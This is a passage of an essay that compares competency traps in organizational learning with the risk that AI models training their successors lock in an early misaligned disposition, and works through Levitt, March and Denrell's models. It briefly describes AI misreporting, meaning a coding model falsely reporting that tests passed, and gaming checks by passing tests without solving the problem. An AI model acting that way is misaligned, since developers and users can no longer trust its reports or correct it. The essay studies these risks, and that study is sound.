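# Competency traps in organizations and the risk of lock-in when AI improves itself

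## What is a competency trap, and why compare it with AI that improves itself?

A competency trap is a state in which an organization keeps using an inferior way of working because its people have become good at it and have had too little practice with anything better. The term belongs to organizational learning, a branch of sociology and management research that studies how organizations change what they do in response to experience. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of the field, gives the standard account. In this account, good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to use that procedure more, so it never gets enough experience with a superior one to make switching worthwhile.

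AI developers now use language models to help build later ones, so the results of one round of training shape the next. This could create something like a competency trap, in which an early bad tendency persists the way an inferior procedure can in an organization. The comparison is mostly inference, and it depends on the details of how organizations learn and how AI models are trained.

### Routines, targets and practice

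Levitt and March use the word "routine" for forms, rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, along with the beliefs that support them. A routine can outlast the people who carry it out, because newcomers learn it through training and imitation without having lived through the events that produced it.

Organizations judge their routines against an aspiration level, the result that counts as success. This level usually follows some average of past results. Levitt and March observe that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. A sales office with a target of 100 orders a month will treat 105 and 150 as similar successes, and 95 as a failure.

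The organization then changes what it does through two mechanisms. In trial and error, it becomes more likely to reuse a routine that met the target and less likely to reuse one that missed it. In search, it draws on a pool of alternatives and adopts better ones as it finds them; how hard it looks depends on its record of success and failure. Later work, much of it March's, uses the terms exploitation (using and refining what is already known) and exploration (trying alternatives whose value is not yet known). These terms do not match the two mechanisms exactly, since trial and error can include trying something new, but in both cases the worry is that an organization that meets its target has little reason to explore.

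Levitt and March use software as an everyday example. An office learns which of several programs to use while its staff get better at the ones they are using. Simple accounts of learning leave out the second process and treat each routine as having a fixed value that experience gradually reveals. But the results the office sees from a program depend both on how well it could work for skilled users and on how skilled the staff are at using it.

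The effect of practice can be large. Studies of aircraft manufacture in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell steadily with the number already built, roughly according to the formula

$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $C_n$ the cost of the $n$th, and $a$ a constant that sets the speed of learning. With $a = 0.32$, every doubling of output cuts the unit cost by about a fifth. Levitt and March report that this learning curve fits production costs reasonably well across many products, firms and countries, though the rate of learning varies a good deal.

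Suppose the first document took the staff 60 minutes with the office's old program. At that rate of learning, after a thousand documents they need about six and a half minutes for each. A better program takes only 40 minutes for the first document and has the same learning rate, so with equal practice it would always take a third less time. But during a one-day trial it will be several times slower than the old one, and the staff would need about 280 documents to match their present speed. If the office goes by what it observes, it will return to the old program, and each further document will add to the staff's greater experience with it.

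Specialization of this kind is an advantage when people practise the routine with the most potential, and a trap only when a better routine is available. Even then, the inferior routine does not always survive. If the new program had taken five minutes on its first document, it would have replaced the old one on the first morning. Levitt and March accordingly expect the status quo to be unstable when the difference in potential is large. A competency trap is an instance of lock-in, a state that the learning process will not leave by itself even though a better one is available. A manager can end the trap by ordering the change and putting up with the slow weeks, but this means overriding what experience with the two programs seems to show.

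The idea grew out of *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March replaced the perfectly calculating firm of economics textbooks with one that follows rules, aims at targets and adjusts both based on results. Levitt and March took from that book the ideas that success makes a routine more likely to recur and that targets move with past performance. In 1985 Scott Herriott, Daniel Levinthal and March modelled what happens when an organization chooses among activities while also improving at them. Levitt and March credit that work with the finding that fast learning can hurt. An organization that settles quickly on whichever routine looks best is more likely to specialize in the wrong one, though quick progress within a new routine makes the trap less likely.

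### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining. The model learns to predict each fragment of text from the ones before it, using an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers.

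Reinforcement learning is the stage closest to what Levitt and March describe. The model produces its own answers and receives a score for each from a human rater, a second model that predicts what human raters would prefer, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. An answer that the model never produces gets no score, and therefore no direct reinforcement, however good it would have been. In this respect, it can be compared to an unpractised routine.

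The comparison has limits. Adjusting a model's weights once changes its behaviour in many situations, including some that never came up in training, so it may improve at things it has not practised. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can restart from one of them, which a firm cannot do with its staff. And because designers build the score, it can differ from what they want. For example, a model scored on software tests can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

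### Loops of self-improvement

A self-improvement loop is a process in which an AI system's outputs, judgements or code help to produce its next version. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define it more narrowly as a process that runs without continuous human supervision and repeats, with the products of earlier rounds feeding later ones. They write that each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". They are describing progress, but the description would apply equally well to a bad habit that grows with each round.

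In the simplest loop, a model trains on its own outputs. It attempts many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that look right, and fine-tuning on those attempts makes similar ones more likely next time. Because the model supplies all the candidates, what it learns depends on which ones the filter keeps.

A model can also grade answers, its own or another model's, and the grades then serve as the training signal. Models' judgements can affect training even earlier, when text is chosen for pretraining. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages whose makers had an existing language model rate documents for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used the classifier to decide which pages to keep. Any later model pretrained on the collection inherits some of the biases in the first model's ratings, even if no one intended it.

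Another kind of loop doesn't change the model's weights. An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that gives it tools, stored notes and instructions for long tasks. The model can rewrite this software, test the new version on a set of tasks, and keep the change if the score goes up. What the agent learns is then stored in files that a person can read, unlike habits stored in weights.

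In the widest loop, AI does AI research: it proposes experiments, writes the training code, runs it, and interprets the results. Fully automated, this becomes recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines as an AI system designing a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Conitzer points out that the term has since become ambiguous, because it's unclear whether it applies when people still carry out some of the steps but AI does enough of the others to speed up the whole process. Conitzer thinks that if those cases count, recursive self-improvement is already happening.

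### How far it had gone by late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By November, Claude's share of the code had passed 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which also describes models supplying the reward signal in training runs and generating and filtering pretraining data. All the loops that feed a model's weights are thus in use at the leading companies, with people still involved to varying degrees.

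AI has automated research more slowly than coding. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, in 800 cumulative hours of work and for about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. This fits Anthropic's broader account, in which Claude excels once someone has set the goal but is weaker at choosing one. The company wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later company figures, in which the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed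 with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Part of the conflict is probably about what the term means. The News International explains it as AI systems assisting scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which is Conitzer's looser reading, and a lab can have plenty of such assistance without a measurable change in its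 overall pace. But "major factor" is still a stronger claim than the October finding seems to allow. The October report deserves more weight on pace because it is a formal risk assessment, while Kavukcuoglu's claim was a remark in an interview.

The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic, where staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence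 that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also raises a standing objection to any inference from such tasks, which is that benchmarks favour work whose success is easy to verify, and much research is not like that.

The exact speed of self-improvement matters less for lock-in than for forecasts of superintelligence. A trap needs experience to carry over from one round to the next, and this already happens. Speed affects how many rounds pass before somebody notices a problem. The human role matters more than speed. As long as people choose the goals and write the scoring rubrics, they are in roughly the same position as the manager in the office and can overrule what the loop has learned, provided they can see that something is wrong.

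### The question

Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. It says models might also be aligned enough to find solutions that people have missed. It presents both as scenarios and gives no evidence for either.

Judging which is more likely requires something to measure. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act a certain way across many situations, and it is misaligned if the action goes against what developers or users intend. For example, a coding model might tend to report that its tests have passed when it has not run them. Let $p_0$ be the share of a fixed and varied set of situations in which it does this at the start, and $p_n$ the share after $n$ rounds of a self-improvement loop. The set has to include situations in which the loop's own scoring would miss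 the false report, because otherwise a fall in $p_n$ might show only that the model had become more selective about when to make false reports.

The competency trap suggests how $p_n$ could rise. If the false report earns a good score, training makes it more likely, and the model gets less practice at the harder task of finding and admitting failures. But a disposition is not obviously a routine, and a firm stuck with poor software still wants good results, whereas a misaligned model may be getting better at the wrong thing. Repeated training might also gradually remove a disposition, or cause drift, which is gradual change in no particular direction. Establishing lock-in therefore requires both a high $p_n$ and a better available state that the loop fails to reach by itself.

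If a model acquires a misaligned disposition early, will improvement by experience correct it (so that $p_n$ falls towards zero), leave it roughly unchanged (so that $p_n$ stays near $p_0$) or strengthen it (so that $p_n$ rises)?

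## How does success with an inferior routine shut out a better one?

In a competency trap, using a routine makes people more competent at it, which brings better results, and those results lead the organization to use the routine more. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, describe this as positive feedback between experience and competence. Choosing whatever works best at the moment is enough to cause it, even if nobody is lazy or afraid of change.

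### The price of switching

A simple model treats the payoff of a routine as its potential, meaning what fully skilled people would get from it, multiplied by the organization's present competence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{payoff} = \text{potential} \times \text{competence}$$

Suppose that each use closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full competence. An organization that starts with competence $c_0$ then has, after $n$ uses,

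$$c_n = 1 - (1 - c_0)\times 0.9^n$$

Routine A has a potential of 10, and the organization's competence at it is 0.6, so it yields 6. Routine B has a potential of 15 but a competence of only 0.3, so it yields 4.5. An organization that chooses the routine with the higher current yield picks A. The next use of A yields 6.4, the one after that 6.76, and the yield climbs towards 10. B stays at 4.5 because nobody uses it. The organization will keep choosing A forever, although B could eventually yield 50% more.

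An organization loses little by switching from A to B early. B yields 4.5 on its first use and 5.55 on its second, a total loss of about 2 compared with the 6 per use that A was yielding at the switch. By the third use, the staff are good enough at B to get 6.5. If the organization has fully mastered A before it tries B, then B has to beat 10, which takes eight uses and a total loss of about 20. The loss from switching is ten times larger because the organization got better at A, even though B itself hasn't changed.

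| | A still pays 6 | A fully practised, pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of B before it pays more than A | 2 | 8 |
| Total loss over those uses | about 2 | about 20 |
| Use of B by which the switch has paid for itself | 7th | 18th |
| Potential a new routine needs to win on its first trial (at competence 0.3) | over 20 | over 33 |

The payback figures compare switching with staying on A, including the progress the staff would still have made with A in the early case. An organization that expects to use one of these routines hundreds of times should accept the loss of 20. A manager who will move to another job after ten uses has less reason to switch, because total results at that point will be about 18 lower than with A and the later gains will go to the successor. Levinthal and March likewise argue that rapid turnover leads decision makers to discount distant and uncertain returns heavily.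 In the example, once the staff are fully practised in A, staying with it is the right choice for anyone who values each use more than about 8% less than the one before. At the start, staying with A would have been right only at a discount of more than 25%.

Rahmandad's *Why myopic policies persist?* collects several cases of this "worse-before-better" pattern. When a factory cuts its planned maintenance, nothing bad happens at first. Later the machines break down more often, repairs take up the maintenance staff's time, and even less is left for planned work. To reverse this, the factory has to do more planned maintenance for a long time before breakdowns become rarer. Similarly, people who divide their time between an old and a new way of working may give up on the new one before they have had enough practice to benefit from it.

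Rahmandad's own model makes the amount a firm can invest depend on its earlier results, and it adds competitors. Both changes shift the best strategy towards quick returns, because a firm that invests for the long term may lose so much of its market that it can't complete the investment. In some competitive conditions, the best strategy is to put everything into the short-term capability. So a firm that keeps an inferior routine hasn't necessarily learned badly. If it would go bankrupt during B's first eight uses, it can't really choose B, and calling the situation a trap would be misleading.

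### Fast and slow learners

Fast learning can raise or lower the risk of a competency trap. Settling quickly on a routine raises it, while improving quickly at a new one lowers it, according to a finding that Levitt and March credit to *Learning from Experience in Organizations* (Herriott, Levinthal and March, 1985).

In the example, suppose the organization alternates between A and B before committing to one. After two uses of each, A yields 6.76 and B yields 6.5. After three uses of each, A yields 7.08 and B yields 7.35. An organization that decides after the second round will choose A and stay with it, whereas one that waits for the third round will choose B. The organization that chose A read its results correctly, since A was ahead when it decided.

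Now suppose the staff learn B faster, so that each use closes three tenths of the gap. B then overtakes a fully practised A after three uses, at a loss of about 8. Learning the old routine faster has the opposite effect, because A reaches 10 sooner, which shortens the period in which switching causes only a small loss.

The argument so far assumes that practice with A does not improve competence at B. Levinthal and March note that lessons from experience can spill over from one activity to another. A moderate spillover is enough to undo the trap. If every use of A also closed a twentieth of the gap in competence at B, B's payoff would rise even while nobody used it. After ten uses of A, B would pay 8.7 and A 8.6, and the organization would switch without having explored.

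This assumption probably matters most for the comparison with AI. Since training may improve a language model at tasks it has not practised, the spillover could be far larger than between two office programs. But spillover helps only if the learner notices it. An organization that tried B once, got 4.5 and still relies on that result will never notice that B has become the better choice.

### The hot stove effect

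The organization in the example knows exactly how well each routine would perform today, but real organizations have to judge from a handful of results that depend partly on luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that this alone creates a bias against some alternatives, even when the organization has had equal practice with all of them. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

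People who underrate an option stop using it, so they get no further results that could correct the mistake. When they overrate an option, they keep using it, and further results bring their opinion down. Denrell and March find that this biases learners against new options and against risky ones, whose early results are more likely to be misleadingly bad.

A learner can form a biased belief about an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) works through a case in which a bad start leads to fewer trials rather than none. The option's results vary randomly around a true value of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. It then takes the simple average of all the results.

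Suppose the first two results average +1. The ten further results will average about zero, and they outnumber the first two, so the final average will be about +1/6. If the first two average −1, there is only one further result to dilute them and the final average will be about −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but the bad ones leave a bigger mark. Denrell derives the size of the bias. If $k$ is the number of first trials, $h$ the number of further trials after a good start, $l$ the number after a bad one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the results, the expected final average is

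$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

With the numbers above, this gives −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average for an option that is worth zero. If the learner stopped after a bad start ($l = 0$), the expected average would be −0.235. The bias disappears when $h$ and $l$ are equal, meaning that the learner decides in advance how often to try the option. It grows as the results get noisier (larger $\sigma$).

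Trusting small samples less does not remove the problem. Denrell looks at Bayesian learners, who start with a correct idea of how good options generally are and weigh every result properly. In a version of the example in which half of all options are worth less than zero, 53% of these learners conclude that theirs is one of them, and 58% do when the results are noisier. Their beliefs are still right on average, because the learners with low opinions hold milder ones, based on fewer trials, while the smaller number with high opinions hold stronger ones.

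The bias fades as trials accumulate, so it persists when a learner stops trying. Denrell cites good experimental evidence for the effect in individuals and field data on executives' risk-taking. A firm can therefore underrate a university's graduates, even if it judges people without prejudice, because its first few hires from there disappointed and it then hired fewer.

The hot stove effect and the competency trap are easy to confuse because in both cases the learner stops using something good. In the hot stove effect, the abandoned option may already be the better one but have had bad luck, whereas in the competency trap it is worse today but would become better with use. A routine that needs practice is exposed to both, because its early results will be poor even with average luck, and bad luck can end the trial before practice helps.

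### A trap for the far-sighted

Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, show that even a rational learner who looks ahead can fall into the trap, unlike the chooser in the worked example, who considers only the next payoff. Their learner follows the optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. It chooses among options with the same overall expected value. Some pay well at first and less with practice, while others pay poorly at first and more with practice. The learner comes to prefer those that start well. Denrell has called this result a rational "competency trap".

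Denrell and Le Mens trace the bias to the same asymmetry in correcting errors. A far-sighted learner knows that a slow starter may improve, so it tolerates some poor results. But it doesn't know how good a given option will become, and it must eventually decide whether to continue. If it gives up on an option that would have turned out well, it never sees the later payoffs. It does see the decline when it overrates an option that starts well and then gets worse, because it is still using that option.

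Since the learner's strategy is already optimal, no other strategy would do better on average with the same information. Removing the bias would mean spending more trials on options that look poor, and most of those extra trials would lose more than they gained. So even a learner with an optimal strategy may end up with the worse routine. Denrell and Le Mens conclude that even well-designed selection systems will be biased against "late-bloomers". This theoretical result rules out the idea that enough foresight would remove the bias, but it concerns an idealized learner and doesn't show how large the bias is in actual firms.

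### Why "explore more" is incomplete advice

The usual remedy for a competency trap is more exploration. In the worked example, a single trial of B would, if anything, make things worse, because its disappointing result of 4.5 would seem to confirm that A is the right choice. An organization that gave B one use in ten would need 80 uses before B overtook a fully practised A. If it didn't know which of ten candidates was the good one and split that tenth of its uses evenly among them, it would need 800. Even these figures hold only if the staff forget nothing between trials. Exploration also slows improvement at what the organization already does, as March (1991) points out in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*.

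*Cautious Exploitation* (Levinthal and Schliesmann, 2025) uses a simulation to separate how often an organization deliberately chooses something other than its current favourite from how far a new result changes its opinion. People tend to conflate the two when they talk about exploration. The simulated organizations choose among 100 options over 100 periods. Each option has a fixed probability of success, which the organization doesn't know. After every result, the organization moves its estimate of that probability some fraction of the way towards 1 if the option succeeded, or towards 0 if it failed.

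Organizations did best when they changed their opinions slowly, by a tenth of the way each time, and always chose the current favourite. They still earned about 21% less than they would have with the best option in every period. Organizations that changed their opinions just as slowly but explored the most did worst, earning about 44% less. Those that changed their opinions very quickly earned about 32% less, however much they explored on purpose.

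The heavy explorers were much better at finding good options. They tried about 60 of the 100 and typically found one near the 99th percentile, whereas the cautious organizations tried seven or eight and found one near the 90th. But the explorers rarely stayed with what they found. If they were using one of the top ten options in the second-to-last period, they had only about a 5% chance of using it again in the last, compared with nearly 100% for the cautious organizations.

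This contradicts earlier simulations in which a moderate amount of exploration did best. Levinthal and Schliesmann reproduce the earlier result and attribute it to how those models represent beliefs. In the older models, an organization's opinion of an option is the average of all its experience with that option, so the first result moves the opinion halfway and later ones hardly move it. This makes the organization rigid, and deliberate exploration compensates. When later results keep their weight, a run of failures is enough to make the organization try something else.

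Levinthal and Schliesmann point out a limit to this finding. When one trial shows plainly what an option is worth, as when Edison tested materials for a light-bulb filament, the difficulty is finding the right option, and deliberate exploration is valuable. The model also leaves out practice, since the simulated options don't improve with use, so it covers only the part of the problem that comes from luck. I expect the case for patience would be stronger with practice included, because eight uses in a row would help B more than an occasional try.

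Denrell and March find that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning protects good options from hasty rejection, but also makes an organization more likely to persist with bad ones. In Levinthal and Schliesmann's simulation, the cautious organizations also got stuck on options outside the top ten more often than the others did. They still did better overall because they gained more from keeping good options than they lost from occasionally keeping bad ones.

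### The failure trap

Levinthal and March suggest that a rapid rise in aspirations can break a competency trap, because results that used to count as success then count as failure and set off a search. In the worked example, a target of 12 would set off a search, because A can never yield more than 10. But B needs twelve uses to reach 12, and until then it will also look like a failure.

Suppose the organization gives every new routine three tries. It gets 4.5, 5.55 and 6.5 from B, gives up, and starts again at 4.5 with routine C. Even if C and every later routine have the same potential as B, the organization will average about 5.5 per use for as long as it keeps switching this way. That is less than the 6 it was getting from A at the start, although every routine it has tried since is better than A.

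Levinthal and March call this the failure trap. Failure leads to search and change, which lead to more failure and more search. They give three reasons: most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly until people have experience with them, and aspirations fall more slowly than they rise. Only the last two are needed to explain the example. The cycle can end with an exceptionally good alternative or a quick fall in aspirations, which may happen when comparable organizations have all been failing.

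An unpractised routine gives weak early results, which contribute to both traps. An organization that already has a satisfactory routine returns to it and stops exploring, while one without a satisfactory routine moves on to the next idea. Levinthal and March consider the competency trap more common, because refining a familiar routine brings clearer and earlier rewards than trying a new one.

But they also note that success can encourage exploration. In the studies of risk-taking that they review, people are cautious when they are slightly above their target. They take more risks when they are well above it, or when they are below it and their survival isn't in doubt. Successful managers also tend to underestimate risks because they have little experience of failure. This overconfidence can lead a firm to try experiments that a better-informed manager would have refused. The trap should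 therefore be strongest in organizations that are doing well enough, but not spectacularly well.

### Learning at several levels

Organizations learn at several levels at once. A firm learns which markets to enter and how to operate in each, and an army learns which technology to adopt and how to use it. Levinthal and March argue that learning at one level can substitute for learning at another. If the people who carry out a policy are good at coping with its faults, their superiors feel less pressure to change the policy.

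Their example is an arms manufacturer whose government cuts military spending. The firm's operating managers respond sensibly by finding foreign buyers for the same weapons. This works, but it hides the larger question of whether the firm should still depend on military sales. Similarly, when customers learn to work around a product's defects, its maker has less reason to fix them.

Skilled and adaptable staff can make a trap deeper. In the worked example, the staff's progress with A from 6 to 10 is learning at the lower level. If management wants a payoff of 9, the staff will deliver it after fourteen uses, and nobody may ever ask whether A was the right routine. If the staff had been unable to improve, the payoff would have stayed at 6 and management would have had to look for another routine.

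Self-improvement loops have a similar structure. The model learns to score well, and the developers decide what the score should reward. When scores rise, developers could feel less pressure to examine the scoring, much as foreign sales relieved the pressure on the arms manufacturer. This inference from firms to AI development is weaker where developers test the model in ways that don't depend on the score.

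An organization's structure partly determines whether anyone notices the higher-level problem. Levinthal and March observe that separate departments with buffers between them, such as stocks of half-finished goods, learn more easily from their own results because fewer outside influences affect those results. But the buffers also hide problems from the rest of the organization. Closely connected departments notice each other's problems sooner but find it harder to work out the cause.

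Over time the substitution also affects the ability to learn. The part of an organization that does the adapting gets better at it, while the part that is spared the effort loses its skills. When a change comes that the lower level can't absorb, the people who must choose a new strategy may be badly out of practice. *The Myopia of Learning* describes a similar pattern in powerful firms, which become skilled at influencing their surroundings and lose the ability to respond to them.

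People get better at exploration with practice. *Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature*, which uses a model of organizational learning, proposes that success at the very beginning can do more harm to an organization's later performance and survival than success that comes later, because competence at exploring takes a long time to develop. An organization that succeeds early may specialize before it has learned how to look for alternatives.

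## How does learning from shared beliefs use up variety?

March's 1991 simulation models an organization as people who hold beliefs, rather than as a single learner choosing among routines. These people learn from each other indirectly, through a common set of beliefs that the organization collects from them. The simulation leaves out practice and luck, so neither the competency trap nor the hot stove effect can occur in it. The organization still gets stuck, because the more its members agree with the common beliefs, the less they can add to them.

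### The rules

In March's model, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no questions, which he calls dimensions. The right answer to each is set at random to +1 or −1, with equal chances. Each of the organization's 50 members has a belief of +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) on every question, with each value equally likely at the start. The organization also has a code, which represents its procedures, norms, rules and forms. The code covers the same questions and starts at 0 on all of them.

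In every period, the organization updates the code using the members who are right on more questions than the code is. On each question it takes the majority view of this better-informed group, ignoring anyone without an opinion. If that view differs from the code, the code changes with probability

$$1 - (1 - p_2)^k$$

where $k$ is the size of the majority (votes for minus votes against) and $p_2$ sets how fast the code learns. Rodan (2005), who worked from March's own program in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, writes the rule in this form. The members then learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's belief with probability $p_1$.

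Nobody tests a belief against reality. Reality only determines who counts as better informed, so the organization can tell which people know more but not which of their beliefs are right. Similarly, a company might know which of its sales regions do well but not which of their habits are responsible.

### One update by hand

Take an organization with four questions and four members, and suppose that the right answer to every question is +1.

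| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Cleo | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Ada, Ben and Cleo know more than the empty code, and Dan doesn't. With $p_2 = 0.5$, the code adopts +1 on question 2 with probability 0.75, because the vote is two to none. On each of the other questions the majority leads by one vote, so the probability is 0.5. If all four changes happen, the code is right on three questions, more than any single member. But it is wrong on question 3, because two of the three members it learned from were wrong.

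Only Cleo can correct the code's wrong answer to question 3, and she first has to know more than the code. To do so, she must copy its right answers to questions 1 and 4 without also copying its wrong answer to question 3, and she is equally likely to copy any of them. If she copies slowly ($p_1 = 0.1$), the code eventually ends up with the right answer to question 3 about 29% of the time. If she copies fast ($p_1 = 0.9$), it does so only about 4% of the time, because she usually copies all three answers at once, and then nobody in the organization disagrees with the mistake.

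### Slow members and a fast code

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. As long as nobody left and reality stayed the same, the members and the code always reached complete agreement, and after that nothing changed. Some of the beliefs they agreed on were false. In Rodan's version, the final level of knowledge was between 0.70 and 0.82, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and complete accuracy scores 1. This means roughly 85% to 91% of the answers were right.

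When the organization ends up without the right answer to a question, it has almost certainly lost one that some member had at the start. The chance that none of its 50 members begins with the right answer to a given question is $(2/3)^{50}$, or about one in 600 million.

Organizations gained by far the most knowledge when members copied the code slowly and the code learned from members quickly. A member who copies fast gains right away, since the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by learning from people who differ from it, and fast copying eliminates those differences. When members copied fast, the organization did better if the code learned slowly. Slow learning delays agreement, so an organization in a hurry may still prefer fast copying.

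March also mixed fast copiers ($p_1 = 0.9$) with slow ones ($p_1 = 0.1$). An organization with half of each ended up knowing more than one where everyone copied at the average rate of 0.5, and the same was true at other average rates. While the organization was learning, the slow copiers contributed most of the new knowledge and the fast copiers got most of the benefit. This creates a free-rider problem. Each member would be better off copying fast, but if they all do, the organization learns less.

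The main pattern has been replicated. In *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018) rebuilt the simulation from March's published description, ran each setting 10,000 times and got the same ordering. They later found steps in March's program that his article doesn't mention, and attributed small numerical differences to those steps. *Replicating agent-based models* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) examines such disparities.

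However, the advantage of slow copying depends on what people believe at the start. In March's model, members begin with about a third of their beliefs right, a third wrong and a third blank. Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15% of each member's beliefs with wrong answers, leaving about 28% right and 43% wrong. The final code was then right on about 17% of questions when most members copied slowly and 35% when most copied fast, compared with over 70% under March's assumptions.

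A majority vote among many people turns a moderate lean in their beliefs into near unanimity. In organizations that started with too many wrong beliefs, the code was wrong on 84% of questions after two periods and right on only 7%. Because the code learns from members who are more accurate than it is, a code this bad can learn from people with many false beliefs. Members who copy the code slowly are exposed to its errors for longer before everyone agrees, so they lose more of what they knew. Fast copying did better than slow copying once members' starting beliefs were about 10% worse than in March's model. Slow copying preserves the variety of beliefs people start with, but that helps only if enough of those beliefs are right.

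### Turnover in a changing world

In a second set of runs, March gave each member a fixed probability per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. This lowered the average member's knowledge, because newcomers know less than the people they replace. But when members copied the code quickly, moderate turnover improved it. Most of what long-serving members know is already in the code, whereas newcomers disagree with it more often and are occasionally right. When members copied the code slowly, there was already enough disagreement, and turnover only did harm.

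Turnover matters much more when reality changes. March gave every answer a 2% chance of flipping in each period, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ both at 0.5. With no turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then fell to the level of chance and fluctuated around it. Once everyone agrees, no member's beliefs are more accurate than the code, so the organization has no one to learn from and the shared beliefs stay fixed even as reality changes.

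The flipping rate determines how fast the decline happens. A code that has stopped changing keeps 96% of its advantage over guessing each period. If it was perfectly accurate when it froze, it will be right on about 56% of the questions after 50 periods and 51% after 100.

Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevented this, and the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew nothing about the changes. Their beliefs were random, but some happened to fit the new reality better than the code did, and the organization could recognize the people who held them. March adds that the benefit would shrink considerably if the organization hired people whose beliefs were already close to the code.

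In Rodan's version, the best turnover rate in a static world was around 1% per period, which raised knowledge by an average of 8% over having no turnover. In a changing world, the average gain was 42%. Above a turnover rate of about 3% in the static world, or 10% in the changing one, organizations whose members copied fast did better than those whose members copied slowly. With enough new people arriving, variety no longer runs out, and the main problem becomes teaching them what the organization already knows.

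These rates shouldn't be applied to actual firms, because in the simulation a period has no fixed length, training a newcomer costs nothing, and people who leave take no practised skills with them.

### Learning without a code, and learning by experiment

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the central code to test whether the result depends on it. Members of their simulated organization instead copy the majority view among their better-performing contacts. Most contacts are inside small subgroups, and the researchers varied the number of links between subgroups.

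Organizations learned the most when about a tenth of the links crossed subgroup boundaries. With more of these links, they learned faster at first, but everyone became alike sooner. When everyone was in contact with everyone else, the final score was only about 37 out of 100. Complete isolation preserved the most variety, but the score was close to zero.

That last result is partly due to how Fang and colleagues score beliefs. They group beliefs in bundles of five, and a bundle scores nothing unless all five are right. More than half of all groups of seven would start with no member who had a complete bundle, so a cut-off group often has nobody worth copying. An organization doesn't benefit from disagreement between groups if good ideas can't spread from one group to another.

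*Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) keeps the code and adds direct learning between members. It also distinguishes near colleagues from distant ones and includes tacit knowledge, which people can't write down as rules. According to a review by Chanda and colleagues, this version implies that contact with distant colleagues becomes redundant when the code already carries knowledge between them. The review also describes a 2016 model by Miller and Martignoni in which people forget as well as learn. In that model, more learning from one another often increased the variety of beliefs, so copying doesn't always use up variety.

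Rodan let members experiment by replacing one of their beliefs with a random guess. In one version they could do this on any question, in another only where the code contained no belief, and in a third only where they had no belief themselves. In a changing world, only unrestricted guessing sustained learning. The two restricted versions, which protected what people thought they knew, reached about 12% of full knowledge at best, and none when members copied fast.

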